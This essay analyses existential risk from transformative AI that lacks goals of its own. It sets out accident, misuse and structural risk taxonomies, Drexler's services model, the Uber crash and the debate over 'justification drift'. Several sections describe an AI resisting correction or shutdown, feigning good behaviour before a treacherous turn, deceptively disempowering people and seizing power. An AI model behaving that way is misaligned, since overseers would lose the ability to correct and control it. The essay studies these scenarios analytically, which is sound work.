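# Accident, misuse and structural risk from transformative AI without goals of its own

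## Transformative AI, independent goals and the original misalignment argument

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI leads to human extinction or another permanent disaster for humanity. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace this worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines one day ruling the world, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who expected them eventually to take control. In the best-known modern argument, an AI system far more capable than its makers pursues aims they never intended, and they cannot stop it.

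Some researchers instead suppose that AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did while pursuing only the goals people give it, and ask what could still go wrong. Their answers usually fall under accident, misuse and structural risk. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and circumstances and would stay much the same if any one person or system behaved better. Other writers disagree about whether this approach broadens the original concern or gives up the argument for it.

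The harm at issue is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, since most of the current debate is about that. Vold and Harris report that few scholars limit the term to extinction. The wider meaning matters a good deal for AI that obeys people, because a dictatorship that such AI made impossible to overthrow might leave most people alive and still be an existential catastrophe. Both meanings set a high bar. Even nuclear war, which could kill on an unprecedented scale, has a fairly low probability of causing human extinction, according to experts.

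### What makes AI transformative

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, was preparing to make AI risk a major priority. It roughly defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

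Because that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which AI passes if it meets any of three conditions. The first is that AI can do all the work of human scientists, without their help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a change. The second is that AI can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is that the main driver of such a change is a technology made up largely of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

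Both definitions concern AI's effects on the world, so a system can meet either one without wanting anything or resembling a human mind. Karnofsky contrasted his term with three more restrictive ones: superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest; artificial general intelligence, which could do any intellectual task a person can; and high-level machine intelligence, which could do most human professions as well as a typical human. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world without being any of these. Karnofsky wanted the broader term partly because such a system could carry different risks from a superintelligence. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly criticizes the older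 terms for implying that we should be concerned mostly with systems that are human-like or very general.

The threshold for impact is still very high. In a later note, Open Philanthropy stressed that it meant impact of an "extremely large magnitude", well beyond what people ordinarily mean by a fourth industrial revolution.

### The original misalignment argument

Karnofsky's definition is silent on goals, and the original misalignment argument depends on them. Its most influential advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Bostrom. Yudkowsky (2008) contributed a chapter to the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The argument has five premises:

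1. People build AI far more capable than themselves.
2. That AI pursues goals of its own (the goal premise).
3. Those goals probably differ from what people want.
4. Power and survival help with almost any goal, so the AI seeks both.
5. An AI that capable could prevail over human opposition.

If all five hold, humanity stands to permanently lose control of its future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived.

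Other authors divide the reasoning differently. AI Impacts, a research group that has compiled a list of arguments for existential risk from AI, reaches the goal premise in two steps: people will build AI systems as agents, which pursue goals autonomously, and they will not work out how to give those agents goals compatible with human welfare. Vold and Harris reconstruct a weaker argument. They conclude only that it is possible to build AI that threatens humanity, and they judge the probability very low.

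In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues begin their case for the premise about capability with I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines clever enough to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. Vold and Harris point out that more recent versions of the argument do not need an intelligence explosion, partly because people have their own incentives to keep improving AI. To support the premise that AI could prevail, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both compare humans facing AI to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

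In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated two theses that support the middle of the argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Some critics reply that a superintelligence would understand morality better than people do and would therefore be kind. Bostrom answers that an agent could be superb at choosing means but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts, if there are any.

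The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so it cannot by itself show that an AI's goals will *probably* differ from human ones. The argument also needs a premise about how people build AI. Swoboda and colleagues point to the difficulty of specifying what one wants, which the story of King Midas illustrates. Bostrom adds that an AI that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare.

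The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. An agent that cared only about calculating digits of pi would have reason to gather resources without limit, and to remove people if it expected to calculate more digits that way. Bostrom adds that these reasons depend on the agent's goals and circumstances. The reason to survive, for instance, comes from having a goal that concerns the future, and an agent among rivals of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile.

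Now suppose the goal premise is false, and the AI has no goals of its own. The premise about capability still holds, since people can still build AI far more capable than themselves. The premise that the AI's goals differ from human ones no longer applies. Power and survival still help with most goals, but the goals now belong to the people giving the instructions, so any reason to seek power is theirs too. We therefore can't infer from an AI's great capability that it would take over. An AI able to defeat humanity would have no motive to try, though someone directing it might use it to do so.

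### Tools, delegated goals and independent goals

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes three kinds of machine. A specialised system that can think only about a restricted set of problems might be a mere tool. A general superintelligence could make its own plans but have serving humanity, or one particular person, as its highest goal, with no wish to revolt. Another superintelligence could care only about making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal.

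A tool has no goals. A translation program, for example, turns one text into another and stops. An agent with delegated goals plans and takes initiative, but it pursues an aim because a person set it and drops the aim when that person says so. An agent with independent goals pursues aims that the people directing it did not give it and would not accept, and keeps pursuing them even when people try to correct it. The term "human-directed AI" covers both tools and agents with delegated goals.

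Alignment researchers use a related term, intent alignment. An AI is intent-aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The term describes only the AI's aim, so an intent-aligned system can still misunderstand an order, know too little to carry it out safely, or serve someone with vile purposes. Bostrom raised this last risk in 2003, when he warned that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves. He listed this alongside programming error as a way the project could go wrong.

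The paperclip maker, the most famous illustration of the misalignment argument, fits awkwardly with the premise that the AI has goals of its own, because its goal came from people. In Bostrom's telling, well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it turns the earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. The goal becomes independent only when the machine resists correction. If it stopped when its owners told it to, the episode would be an accident with human-directed AI.

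An agent judges every option by its current goals, including the option of letting someone change those goals, which gives it a reason to resist the change. In 2003 Bostrom used this point to offer reassurance that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not choose to become unfriendly. The same reasoning implies that a superintelligence that starts out with a mistake in its goals will keep that mistake. This step is central to Swoboda and colleagues' restatement of the argument, in which people fail to specify what they want, they notice the AI doing something else, and the AI resists when they try to shut it down or change its goals.

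An AI could therefore acquire independent goals in more than one way. Training might give it aims that nobody chose, or it might resist changes to an aim that a person gave it. In the paperclip case, instrumental convergence helps to produce the independent goal, whereas in the five-premise version it only describes what an AI with such a goal would do next. This makes the goal premise harder to discard than it looks, because one has to suppose that the AI accepts correction as well as that people write its instructions. Bostrom's loyal superintelligence suggests how an AI might come to accept correction. If its highest goal is to do what a certain person wants, it has no reason to resist when that person changes their mind.

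### Drexler's services model

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest description of transformative AI without independent goals. In Drexler's model, called Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence belongs to a large and growing collection of services that each perform some task, and no single machine has to possess all of it. One of these services is the development of new services.

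Drexler argues that this could reach superhuman levels. If advances in AI let people automate any human task, they can also automate the tasks that make up AI research, piece by piece. Progress in AI would then speed up further progress, much as Good imagined, but the improvement would come from separate research jobs, such as designing training algorithms, benchmarks and chips, and no agent would need to rewrite itself. Services that broad would easily pass Karnofsky's test, since they could do the work of scientists and of most people with jobs.

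Drexler's standard example is translation, a task that ends when the system outputs the translated text. Deep knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry would improve the translations, and he sees no reason why such knowledge, even at a superhuman level, should make the system behave strategically. Any computation it used for its own survival would be wasted, and developers who optimise for quality and cost would tend to remove it. He writes that well-optimised components of AI development systems will likewise have no spare computing time for thinking about world domination.

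Drexler also uses orthogonality to limit instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with a small goal that can be completed this afternoon, and a system with such a goal gains nothing by amassing resources. Bostrom's wording leaves room for this, since he claims convergence for a wide range of goals, not all of them. But one of his footnotes shows that a goal needs more than a modest target to be bounded. An agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips could finish them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as it gave up nothing it cared about by doing so. The task also needs limits on time and resources, and Drexler describes services as having both.

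His model is therefore partly a description and partly advice about how to build AI, and he does not present it as safe. He finds no clear line between harmless services and dangerous agents, and he thinks powerful services would make dangerous agents easier to build. One of his hard cases is a learning system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might crash a power grid to profit from a fall in prices. A person sets that goal, but no amount of money would complete it, and the system begins to resemble the paperclip maker. Defenders of the original argument expect tools to turn into agents of this kind.

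Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, Drexler thought his model fitted AI development quite well, even though language models had developed very differently from what he had anticipated. He was judging his own theory, and a good fit with how companies organise AI work would not show that their systems will keep accepting correction as they become more capable.

Drexler expects that, if he is right about the machines, attention will move to what people choose to do with them. Human organisations would still want survival, resources and better technology, and superhuman services would help them get these. The first question is therefore how much risk of existential catastrophe remains if AI transforms the world but pursues only the purposes people give it. AI Impacts lists several arguments for risk that require no independent goals: AI could speed the invention of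 other catastrophic technologies and put them in more hands, it could let some people impose a future that most others would find terrible, and it could sharpen competition until everyone loses. AI Impacts also records an objection to the argument about people imposing their values, which is that it applies to anything that gives people power and so fails to single out AI. That objection leads to the second question, which is whether someone who once feared AI with goals of its own, and now relies on these arguments instead, has added to the case for existential risk or conceded that its best-known argument does not work.

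## How AI risks are sorted into accident, misuse and structural

By 2019, most writers on the dangers of AI sorted them into misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, and accidents, in which the system does something nobody intended. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe thought this division missed a great deal. Their 2019 paper for policymakers, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, kept both categories and added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology. Its examples include self-driving cars, missiles and railways. None of these requires an AI with goals of its own, so the scheme suits the study of risks from human-directed AI.

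### Misuse, accident and the last step before the harm

Misuse, in their account, means using AI unethically, and the clearest cases involve malice. They mention faked video and audio for political disruption, automated phishing, and drones that could carry explosives to a target. Accident means that an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. People who worry about misuse tend to borrow from fields such as biotechnology, where the same research can serve medicine or weapons, and propose limits on who can obtain a dangerous system. Those who worry about accidents look to engineers, who try to make systems easier to inspect and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

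This definition of accident is broader than the everyday one. It includes the scenario in the original misalignment argument, where an AI takes power against its makers' wishes, because nobody intended that behavior. Assuming that AI has no goals of its own rules out that kind of accident but leaves the rest, such as the car that misreads the road.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the accident and misuse categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain of causes is often much longer and offers many more places to intervene.

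Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to cause it. Armies needed trains to mobilise, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so one that feared attack could not easily take a small precaution and wait. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But if this interpretation is right, the railways made war more likely even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

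### The counterfactual test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking what would happen to the risk if one agent behaved differently. From the misuse and accident perspectives, harm would be much less likely if a single agent's conduct changed, for example because a criminal lost access to the system or an engineer took more care. From the structural perspective, such a change would leave the risk about the same in many situations. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

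Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose ten hikers cross a slope, and each independently has a 30% chance of setting off an avalanche. The chance of an avalanche is then about 97%. If one hiker stays at home, it falls only to 96%. If all ten cross a gentler slope, where each has a 3% chance of setting one off, the chance of an avalanche is 26%. With only two hikers on the original slope, the chance is 51%, and it drops to 30% if one of them stays at home.

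Whether a risk counts as structural can depend on how many actors are involved, and nobody knows how many organisations will be able to build the most powerful AI systems. If ten companies of similar ability are all tempted to skip safety work, one company's restraint changes little, so the risk counts as structural. If one company is far ahead of the others, its restraint could change a great deal.

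### Two directions of cause

The structural perspective covers both how AI can change the situations in which people make decisions and how those situations can change the way people build and use AI.

The best-developed example of AI changing the situation is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack partly by having a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. States protect this ability by making missiles and submarines hard to find. AI could make them easier to find by collecting and processing much more data. A state that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if the fighting that followed involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

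They see a similar pattern in computer security, where many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders, which would push states to break into each other's networks before a crisis starts. They also list monopoly, the replacement of workers and the loss of privacy. Those harms are structural too, but they are far less severe than an existential catastrophe, so we can't judge how bad a risk is from the label alone.

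Competition in turn affects what people are willing to build. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. An official in that position can know that a weapon is prone to accidents and still feel unable to do without it. Within a country, legislatures and courts can change everyone's incentives at once through regulation and liability. No authority can do this for all countries, so governments have to agree among themselves, as they did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

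### The Uber crash under all three headings

In March 2018 a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show how incentives can help cause what looks like a plain accident. They write that commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but the car was later found to have detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

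Nine months after their article appeared, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave a more complicated account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors first detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

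The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the human operator could take over. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

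Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had also fitted it with an emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

All this fits the accident heading well, and better than Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest. The car detected something in good time, but the software failed to identify it or predict its path.

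Misuse fits badly because nobody meant to hurt anyone. The operator broke company rules by using her phone, and managers tested an unreliable car on public roads. Stretching "unethical use" to cover either would make misuse include a lot of ordinary negligence.

The structural reading has some support, though not quite the support Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave it. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second delay because of false alarms. Uber and Volvo both gave technical reasons for switching off Volvo's brakes: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not rank commands from both. The investigators' preliminary findings may help explain the earlier version of the story. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a database entry on those findings, records Uber's statement that it disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer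 control to reduce erratic driving. Erratic driving would also look bad to rivals and to a new boss, so the explanations are compatible. But the NTSB did not list competition among the causes. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

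Some of the investigators' other findings do point to incentives and institutions. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing, and the federal government asked only for voluntary safety reports.

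The counterfactual test is clear for the crash itself, because one agent's better behaviour would have made a large difference. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the woman or hit her more slowly. Uber could probably also have saved her by leaving Volvo's automatic braking on, and after the crash its engineers changed their radar's frequency so that both systems could run together. It is less clear that better behaviour by one agent would have much reduced the chance of *some* company killing someone during a test in Arizona, since any other company testing there faced the same loose rules. A single event can therefore be an accident that one person could have prevented, even when the risk of such events is largely structural.

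### A perspective or a category

If one crash can be both an accident and a product of incentives, the three headings can't be separate boxes. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone make this point in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (They repeat the Uber example with a mistake, writing that a passenger died. The only person in the car was the operator, who was unhurt.)

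Clarke and Whittlestone argue that "structural" is primarily a way of looking at a risk. One can look at any risk this way, by asking which incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to cause harm. It may then make no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, or how much priority structural risk deserves. They suggest asking instead how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how far changing people's incentives could reduce it.

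The shares of risk attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose a catastrophe will happen only if a race leads a company to skip its tests *and* the untested system has a serious fault. Either ending the race or fixing the fault would prevent the catastrophe, so each cause accounts for all of the risk and the shares add up to 200%.

Clarke and Whittlestone still find it useful to distinguish two groups of risks in which structure matters a lot, and these match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions. The first group is AI risks with structural causes. For example, researchers might release a language model because publication helps their reputation, and someone else might use it to spread misinformation, which is also misuse. The second group is risks that AI makes worse even though they don't look like AI risks, such as a nuclear war that begins because states no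 longer trust their second strike.

In Clarke and Whittlestone's case closest to existential catastrophe, competent people with no malicious intent gradually hand over control to increasingly advanced AI because they would otherwise fall behind economically and militarily. Clarke and Whittlestone take this case from stories about failed alignment, however, so the AI in it may not be doing what people want. One would have to show separately that the same could happen with AI that accepts correction.

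Clarke later came to think that even this much sorting mostly adds unnecessary abstraction, a complaint that other critics take much further. Clarke commented on the post that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence, incentives or, often, a mixture of all three, and that it is unclear what would make a risk "mostly" one of them.

Many authors still use "structural" as a category. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats structural risks as a third kind, alongside accident and misuse risks, and defines them by how an AI system shapes its broader environment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made this easy by ending their own article with a discussion of "structural risks" and how leaders might cooperate to address them.

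"Structural" has also picked up other meanings. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, connects it with non-linear causes, such as feedback loops and cascades of small failures. In his example, a minor disruption brings down a highly optimised global supply chain. That could happen even if one company could have prevented it, so it might not count as structural under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Chin finds the existing categories fairly subjective and instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm, whether humans or AI caused it, and whether it required several parties to interact.

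Even without settling these boundaries, we can ask which risks remain when AI systems have no goals of their own. For each risk, we ask whether it would still exist if every AI system accepted correction. The risk in the second-strike example would still exist, but the risk of an AI hiding its plans from its overseers would not.

### Where later schemes put misalignment

The headings matter when someone sets aside a whole category, such as "misalignment" or "accidents", and treats everything else as the remaining risk, because how much this excludes depends on the classification scheme.

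*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) sorts risks by their immediate cause, which is intentional for malicious use, environmental or structural for AI races, accidental for organisational risks, and internal to the AI for rogue AIs. The rogue AI category covers misalignment, including goal drift, in which a system's aims change over time, and proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want. If an AI has no goals of its own, most of the rogue AI category no longer applies, but the other three still do. Some proxy gaming would remain, because a system can pursue the wrong target and still stop when someone tells it to.

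*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence. It sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and in effect splits the old accident category into misalignment and mistakes according to what the AI knew. Misalignment means that an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In a mistake, the AI does not know that its actions will cause harm. For instance, an AI running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

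Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a special sense. They count a harmful output as misaligned if the reason for it lies in the AI system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it, even if it could not put the reason into words. This covers a lending system biased against a minority group and a chatbot that agrees with whatever opinion its user expresses, neither of which has a long-term goal. It also covers their main concern, deceptive alignment, in which an AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. Assuming that AI never has independent goals rules out deceptive alignment but not the biased lending system or the agreeable chatbot, so it removes only part of the misalignment category.

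Shah and colleagues also define misuse narrowly, as a user causing harm against the developer's intent. Suppose a developer told its own AI to help it seize control of a country. The AI would be doing what its developer intended, so this would be neither misuse nor misalignment, and it would not be structural either, because someone intends the harm. Shah and colleagues don't claim that their four areas cover everything, but they omit one of the most obvious dangers of AI that obeys people, a creator who uses it for selfish ends, which Bostrom warned about in 2003. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader definition of misuse, unethical use by anyone, does cover it.

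Shah and colleagues keep the counterfactual test for structural risks and extend it to AI systems. They define these risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that could not have been prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. They add that the causes build up slowly enough to leave time, in principle, to counteract them. Their examples range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to a gradual loss of human control as AI takes over political and economic responsibilities.

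The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability, so that category resembles the broad accident category of 2019. Its systemic category differs somewhat from structural risk, because its sections cover labour markets and human autonomy, and none is devoted to arms races or nuclear stability.

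The table shows where misalignment sits in each scheme and what would remain in that category without independent goals.

| Scheme | Headings | Where misalignment sits | What remains there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Misuse, accident, structural perspective | Accident | Failures of systems that accept correction |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use, AI races, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Rogue AIs | Some proxy gaming |
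| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Its own heading | Bias, flattery and similar faults |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunctions, as loss of control | Unreliable performance |

Google DeepMind's plan deals only with misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think these are much less likely to cause severe harm. They leave out structural risks because, in their view, an AI developer is badly placed to solve them. Each structural risk tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, and people may have to decide through politics what counts as a solution. Shah and colleagues still think technical work can help. For instance, if developers can train a model to meet almost any target, regulators can hold models to standards that are hard to state precisely.

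They leave structural risks out of the plan, although they call these a much bigger category and describe governance as at least as important as the plan's technical work. If AI turned out to have no goals of its own, the plan's defences against deceptive alignment would serve no purpose. The plan would still cover customers who misuse a model, but not mistakes, structural risks or a developer who means harm.

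## The view that changing the argument concedes it

When someone stops expecting AI to have goals of its own but still considers it just as dangerous, a critic can fairly ask whether the fear came before the reasons for it. Several people who have asked this worked on AI risk themselves and wanted the work to continue.

### What *Superintelligence* joined together

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identifies three features of Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom traced the danger to the alignment problem, the difficulty of building an AI that tries to do what people want. He assumed that superintelligence would probably arrive through a sudden jump in one system's capabilities, and he concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

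Adamczewski thinks that Bostrom needs the jump to conclude that catastrophe is likely. A system that leaps ahead of every other AI and every human could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to get its way against everyone else. Its makers could not correct its goals by trial and error, because they might not survive the first serious error. They might also get no warning, since a clever system with the wrong goals would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. If progress is gradual, weaker systems will presumably try to deceive people and fail, and people can learn from those failures.

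Later writers kept only some of these features. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two AI safety researchers, dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem. They argued that if AI spreads through the economy before anyone solves it, human values will gradually lose their influence over the future. Adamczewski found them noncommittal about whether to call this an existential risk.

Others dropped the alignment problem as well. Adamczewski examines three of their arguments: that people might misuse AI, that AI could make war between great powers more likely, and that competition could wear away what people value. None of these depends much on a sudden jump. But he judges that the harms are rarely existential, and that writers had generally worked out the newer arguments in less detail than the early ones.

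Rohin Shah, who later led the writing of Google DeepMind's safety plan, summarised Adamczewski's piece and, like AI Impacts, noted the objection that such arguments do not single out AI. If AI is dangerous only in the way that any powerful technology is, someone deciding whether to work on AI or pandemics needs another reason to choose AI. Shah thought the risks unrelated to alignment could be real but had no idea how likely they were. He was motivated mostly by the much broader thought that AI will have a large impact and it is worth trying to make that impact good.

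Readers of the piece objected that early and recent concerns don't divide so neatly. Early writers worried about whether an AI would keep its values while modifying itself, which has nothing to do with sudden growth. The more recent worry about arms races partly depends on sudden growth, because countries race harder if they expect the first mover to win. One reader added that many people who relied on sudden growth had thought it less than 50% likely but worth preparing for. They could come to doubt it more without having much to retract.

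### Justification drift

Ben Garfinkel, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, had raised a similar concern a few months earlier in a talk to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), he warned the audience to watch for "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for that interest change. He compared this drift to a check-engine light, which doesn't prove that the engine is broken but is a good reason to check it.

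He had reasons to think this community might drift. AI is fun to talk about, and interest in it had become part of the group's culture. Sceptical AI researchers seldom read all the arguments and replied in detail, and sceptics without expertise were afraid of sounding ignorant. Anyone trying to influence the very distant future also has to wait a long time to find out whether it worked.

In the same talk, Garfinkel considered several reasons for working on AI and found gaps in all of them. He was looking for leverage, meaning a chance to change the distant future in a lasting and foreseeably good way. A technology can be enormously important without offering that chance. For example, an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today could probably have done very little about it.

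Garfinkel thought AI could plausibly lead to war between great powers, and that the subject deserved far more research. But nobody had studied it enough to know whether AI would make the world less stable, and a mid-sized war, however terrible, might not affect the distant future much. He also doubted that early decisions about AI would become permanent. Major religions have lasted thousands of years, but he found few other choices that had lasted even centuries, especially ones where people could have predicted which option was good.

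He put the point more strongly two years later in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He said that many of the newer arguments about AI safety consisted of a couple of blog posts, and that he would not have been comfortable advocating millions of dollars in spending or large numbers of career changes on that basis. He added that people would be alarmed if the case for worrying about climate change rested on some blog posts and one book that many readers had moved away from.

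He gave the example of an exchange between Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson thought Christiano had described a familiar problem, in which someone hires an expert, such as a doctor or a mechanic, whose interests differ from their own. According to Hanson, nothing in the economic research on this problem implies that it gets worse when the expert is smarter. Christiano replied, and the discussion then trailed off. Garfinkel thought someone should have gone through that research properly before people used the argument to justify treating misalignment as an existential risk.

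Garfinkel also said that he had become interested in AI risk by reading *Superintelligence*, and had found its argument about a single system causing havoc convincing. By 2020 he thought existential safety failures were about ten times less likely than he had at first. He had become more concerned about other ways AI could affect the long run, but not enough to make up for the drop. This is unusually direct support for the view that changing the argument concedes something, because he had weighed both sets of arguments. But it is one person's rough estimate, and he said he didn't really know how to put a number on it.

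Garfinkel left open whether the original conclusion was true. He compared his position to that of a mathematician who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a published proof. The theorem may still be true, and someone may be able to repair the proof, but until then nobody should treat the matter as settled. Garfinkel thought society was spending far too little on finding out whether the conclusion was right. He pointed out that the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had cost more to make and market than all the AI safety and governance research ever done with the long term in mind, and he thought the field deserved at least five times the film's budget.

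### Six arguments for one conclusion

In early 2019 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo went to a conference on beneficial AI and noticed how much the attendees' reasons for being there varied. Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists six arguments, and a reader can accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

Half of the arguments involve AI with the wrong goals. An AI might ruthlessly maximise a badly chosen target, it might come out of training with goals its makers never intended, or many AIs that don't share human values might come to dominate the economy. Another argument is that nobody, however kind, would use absolute power well over very long periods. Ngo's argument about misuse and vulnerabilities applies even to AI that always tries to do what people intend. Such AI could invent destructive weapons faster than people learn to cooperate,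 or give a dictator automated surveillance and enforcement that nobody could overcome. A software bug could also turn a huge project, such as engineering the climate, into a disaster. The most general argument is that AI's impact will be so large that learning how to direct it must be worthwhile.

More arguments for a conclusion normally make it more likely to be true, but Ngo thought their quality mattered much more than their number, because weak arguments are easy to make up. He also restated Garfinkel's warning that when a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons change, this is a sign of motivated reasoning, especially if people in the field treat those conclusions as socially important. He described this pattern as weak evidence that the arguments were poor.

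Wei Dai, who had taken part in these discussions from the early days, thought this was unfair to the field's founders. Yudkowsky had once proposed an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and Dai took this as proof that Yudkowsky already distrusted people's actual values. Early writers had also hoped for a single dominant power, partly because they feared competition among many powerful AIs. In Dai's view, people had these concerns from the start but wrote about them less clearly than about the danger of maximisers.

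Bostrom's 2003 warning about selfish creators supports Dai, but this concern may not have persuaded many people. Garfinkel said that many people he knew had come to the subject through *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky's essays. If they became interested because of the misalignment argument, other arguments have to be strong enough to keep them interested, whatever the founders had in mind.

Ngo apologised to Dai and offered three possible explanations for the changes. New people might have joined because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and come up with others. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. Or only the emphasis might have changed, because people had misunderstood the proponents or the proponents had overemphasised some of their beliefs. Ngo doubted that any one of these explained everything. He thought that new people and changed minds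 would count slightly against the importance of AI safety, while a change of emphasis would not.

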